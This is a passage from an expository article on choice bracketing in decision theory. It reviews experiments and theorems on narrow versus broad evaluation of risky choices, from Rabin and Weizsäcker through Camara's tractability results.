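Ann dislikes risk in both choices, so she doesn't need to switch from caution to boldness, as prospect theory describes, to lose money. She is safe only if adding a fixed sum never changes her risk premium. Among people who maximize expected utility, this is true only of those with *constant absolute risk aversion*. If such a person dislikes risk, we can write her utility function as $u(x)=-e^{-rx}$, where $r$ is a positive number. For two independent gambles $X$ and $Y$,

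$$E[u(X+Y)]=-E[e^{-rX}]\,E[e^{-rY}]$$

Whatever she chooses for $Y$, the last factor is a positive number that doesn't depend on $X$, so the best choice of $X$ is the same as if $Y$ didn't exist. Such a person would turn down the same gambles with a million dollars in the bank as with a thousand. Rabin and Weizsäcker report wide agreement among economists that other preferences fit people's behavior better, but warn that estimates of risk attitudes depend on what the economist assumes about bracketing.

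Even these people can take a sure loss if the gambles are correlated. Suppose someone has two tickets, one paying $100 if a coin lands heads and the other $100 if it lands tails. If she values each ticket separately at $45, she will sell the pair for $90, although together they are certain to pay $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that, by a version of de Finetti's theorem on bets, only a risk-neutral narrow bracketer can avoid every such loss.

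Even slightly narrow evaluation can lead to dominated choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker consider a person whose evaluation is a weighted average of the utility of her total winnings and the utilities of the separate results. Unless her risk aversion is constant, some pair of choices will lead her to a dominated combination, however little weight she gives to the separate results. Their theorem shows only that such pairs exist, and they may be rare. But if she faces even one such pair, the combination of all her choices is dominated.

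### How many people bracket narrowly

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated Tversky and Kahneman's problem in a London laboratory, with real stakes of up to £10. They also gave a representative sample of Americans this problem and some similar ones, with imaginary stakes. Some participants made the two decisions separately, and others chose directly among the four combinations.

| Problem | Chose the dominated combination, decisions shown separately | Chose it, combinations shown |
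|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's, real money | 28% | 0% |
| Tversky and Kahneman's, US survey | 66% | 6% |
| Win $850, or an even chance of winning $100 or $1,600; lose $650, or an even chance of losing $1,550 or winning $100 | 40% | 3% |
| Nothing, or an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600; lose $500, or an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing | 50% | 29% |

The first three rows are good evidence of narrow bracketing, because the possible results were the same in both presentations. The last row is harder to explain. The popular combination there is an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even, and the better one is an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. Yet 29% of participants chose the worse one even when they were shown the combinations. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this, so something besides narrow bracketing must have caused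 part of the 50%.

They also fitted a statistical model to the survey answers and estimated that people made about 89% of the decisions narrowly. A person with the model's average preferences could lose about $183 in a single pair of choices with payoffs between −$1,550 and $2,500. The model assumes everyone has the same preferences, which is surely false, but the estimate hardly changed when narrow and broad bracketers were allowed to have different preferences. People who were good at mathematics were about as likely to bracket narrowly as anyone else.

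Tversky and Kahneman's problem can show that a person doesn't bracket broadly, but she might not bracket narrowly either. Ellis and Freeman designed experiments that test for both. Their participants divided up several budgets at once, and only the total mattered for what they received. The same budget appeared alongside different ones. A narrow bracketer should divide it the same way every time, whereas a broad bracketer should adjust to what the other budgets offer. The budgets involved investments, money for other people, and imaginary goods whose value the experimenters had fixed.

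In the version published in 2024, Ellis and Freeman report that 40–43% of participants behaved consistently with narrow bracketing and 0–16% with broad bracketing, depending on the experiment. A large share fitted neither exactly. When they matched each person to the model that best predicted her choices, adjusting for how much each model rules out, narrow bracketing best described 74%, broad bracketing 13%, and something in between 6%. Most people therefore seem to bracket either narrowly or broadly, rather than taking partial account of their other choices.

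People also seem to treat the choices in an experiment separately from the rest of their finances. Someone choosing between cash now and more cash later could compare the offer with the interest a bank would pay or charge. *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing* reports an experiment that made this comparison easy by paying participants through instant bank transfers, but the evidence suggests that they didn't make it.

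### Mistake or useful shortcut?

A person who brackets narrowly avoids having to work out combined results, which might be worth an occasional loss. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, tested this explanation with online workers who decoded letter sequences for pay. One group chose between 15 sequences for $6 and 30 sequences for a higher total. A second group had to decode 15 sequences for $2, and chose between no extra work for another $4 and 15 extra sequences for more. Both groups faced the same totals. In one comparison, the first group wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional 15 sequences, but the second wanted only $2.07. A third group, with no compulsory sequences, wanted $2.31. The second group seems to have ignored the compulsory work when judging the extra work.

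Fallucchi and Kaufmann conclude that this was a mistake, since a participant could avoid it by adding 15 to 15 and $2 to the payment. They are right that the sums took almost no effort. The second group also hardly had to look for the connection, because the compulsory work appeared at the top of the page on which they chose. The shortcut could be defended as a way to avoid looking for connections in every decision, which would take effort and usually reveal nothing important, but that defence is weak here because so little looking was needed.

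Narrow bracketing may be more useful as a form of self-control. Koch and Nafziger (2016), in *Correlates of Narrow Bracketing*, found that people who made dominated choices between lotteries tended to score low on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer. Setting narrow goals or budgets did not seem to come from such errors, and Koch and Nafziger describe it as a tool for overcoming self-control problems. For example, someone who allows herself $50 a week for restaurants will sometimes miss a dinner worth the money, but without the limit she might spend $200. Goals for single decisions, like those of Kim's agents, could bring the same benefit.

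### When a problem can stand alone

Nobody can consider all their decisions together. Bengt Hansson's examples of the gambler and the businessman show why people need to treat the current decision separately from the rest, but they don't show when it is safe to do so.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann give a precise condition for people who care only about total results. Narrow and broad bracketing always lead to the same choices only if preferences are independent of context and the value of two results together is the sum of their separate values:

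$$U(X+Y)=U(X)+U(Y)$$

(The proof assumes a common measure such as money, and some continuity.) Decoding doesn't satisfy this condition if the thirtieth sequence is more tiring than the first. Few preferences satisfy it exactly, but a person's preferences may come close enough for the decisions she faces. Someone with a comfortable income can judge two $5 bets separately, because winning or losing the first hardly changes her attitude to the second.

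The condition assumes that she uses the same values in both decisions. If her goals differ between them, she can lose money even when each standard is additive. The person in the earlier example values a free weekend at $300 when she wants to see her friends and at $200 when she is saving for a house. On Monday, thinking of her friends, she pays $280 to get out of working one weekend. On Tuesday, thinking of the house, she agrees to work another weekend for $220. She now has as many free weekends as before and $60 less. Unless the two weekends differ in a way that matters to her, she would have done better by either goal to refuse both offers. To avoid such losses, she needs one exchange rate for every decision in which she can trade weekends for money.

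The man with the two menus doesn't need a common standard in this way. He eats seafood on holiday and steak at lunch, and neither meal uses up anything he wants for the other. Each dish is the best by the standard he applies to that meal. He would lose only if he traded one meal by the standard he uses for the other, for example by paying to change his lunch order while thinking about his holiday. His conflict may still reveal something odd about his desires, but it doesn't leave him worse off. The student's two questions, by contrast, are about the same job, so at most one of her answers is a good guide for her.

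Coherence with decisions that a person will never face matters even less. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara, 2020) cites an argument by Charles Manski that a person's choices from menus she was not offered can't affect how well she does. On this view, if nobody ever offers her a donkey in a blue hat, she loses nothing by having incoherent preferences about them, or none at all. The argument is weaker before she knows what she will be offered, since she then has some reason to prepare for the more likely choices.

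### Too many choices to combine

Some decisions affect one another but are too numerous to judge together. Thirty decisions with two options each can be combined in 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, ways. Someone who takes them one at a time has to evaluate only 60 options.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, calls a way of choosing *tractable* if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Suppose a person chooses in a tractable way, maximizes expected utility, and treats the different parts of an outcome as interchangeable, as an investor treats income from different assets. Camara proves that her utility function must then be a sum of separate parts:

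$$u(x)=u_1(x_1)+u_2(x_2)+\dots$$

With such a function, she can bracket narrowly and lose nothing. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

This severe restriction makes her neutral toward risk if she cares only about her total income. It excludes even constant absolute risk aversion, because Camara allows correlated gambles, like the tickets on heads and tails. Rabin and Weizsäcker showed that constant absolute risk aversion is safe when the gambles are independent.

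People have more freedom when the parts of an outcome are not interchangeable. In Camara's example, someone must choose where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. She can work out what she would buy in each place and then choose the place, without considering sunscreen and coats together. Camara calls this *dynamic choice bracketing*. Under a stronger assumption about computation, it describes everyone who maximizes expected utility in a tractable way. It is feasible only if the interactions between decisions are limited enough. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) describes a similar method for two sources of risk. A person replaces the second risk with a certainty equivalent for each result of the first, then evaluates the first.

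Many reasonable aims do not have the form that these methods need. Suppose a person wants to maximize the expected square root of her total winnings, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. She makes 100 choices, each between two bets, and there are 102 equally likely states. The first bet pays $1 in each of two states, which are the same for every choice. The second pays $1 in only one state, which is different for each choice.

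If she brackets narrowly, she always takes the first bet, because it is twice as likely to pay. She then has 2 chances in 102 of winning $100, which is worth 2/102 × √100, or about 0.20. Always taking the second bet would give her 100 chances in 102 of winning $1, worth about 0.98. The gap widens as the number of choices grows. With 10,000 choices of the same kind, narrow bracketing would get her only about 2% of what she could get from the second bets.

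She can do much better by remembering what she has already chosen, even if she ignores what is still to come. Camara calls this a *greedy* method. In the example with 100 choices, she would take the first bet once and the second bet 99 times, which is worth 101/102, or about 0.99, the most that any combination can achieve. Camara proves that, for a broad class of aims like this one, the greedy method always achieves at least half of the best possible result. The greedy method violates the expected utility axioms, and no tractable method that satisfies them can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result as the number of choices grows.

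Here the person who insists on coherence does worse, whereas money pumps are supposed to show that incoherent people lose out. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends Global Coherence on the grounds that it leads to better results. Unlike Kim's argument about descriptions that nobody can grasp, this objection applies even when each bet is easy to understand and the person knows exactly what she wants from all of them.

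The theorem concerns what happens as problems grow, so it sets no limit on any particular collection of choices. A computer could check every combination of thirty bets, and a method could store the right answer to one large problem. Nor does the theorem excuse a student who has only two questions about the same job.

Many practical problems lie between these extremes. Camara's earlier paper describes an insurance company that must accept or reject contracts from many clients, whose losses may depend on the same events. The company may be unable to find the best set of contracts, but it can still compare each new policy with those it has already sold. If it insures a hundred houses in one valley, it should consider them together before adding another, because a single wildfire could destroy them all.
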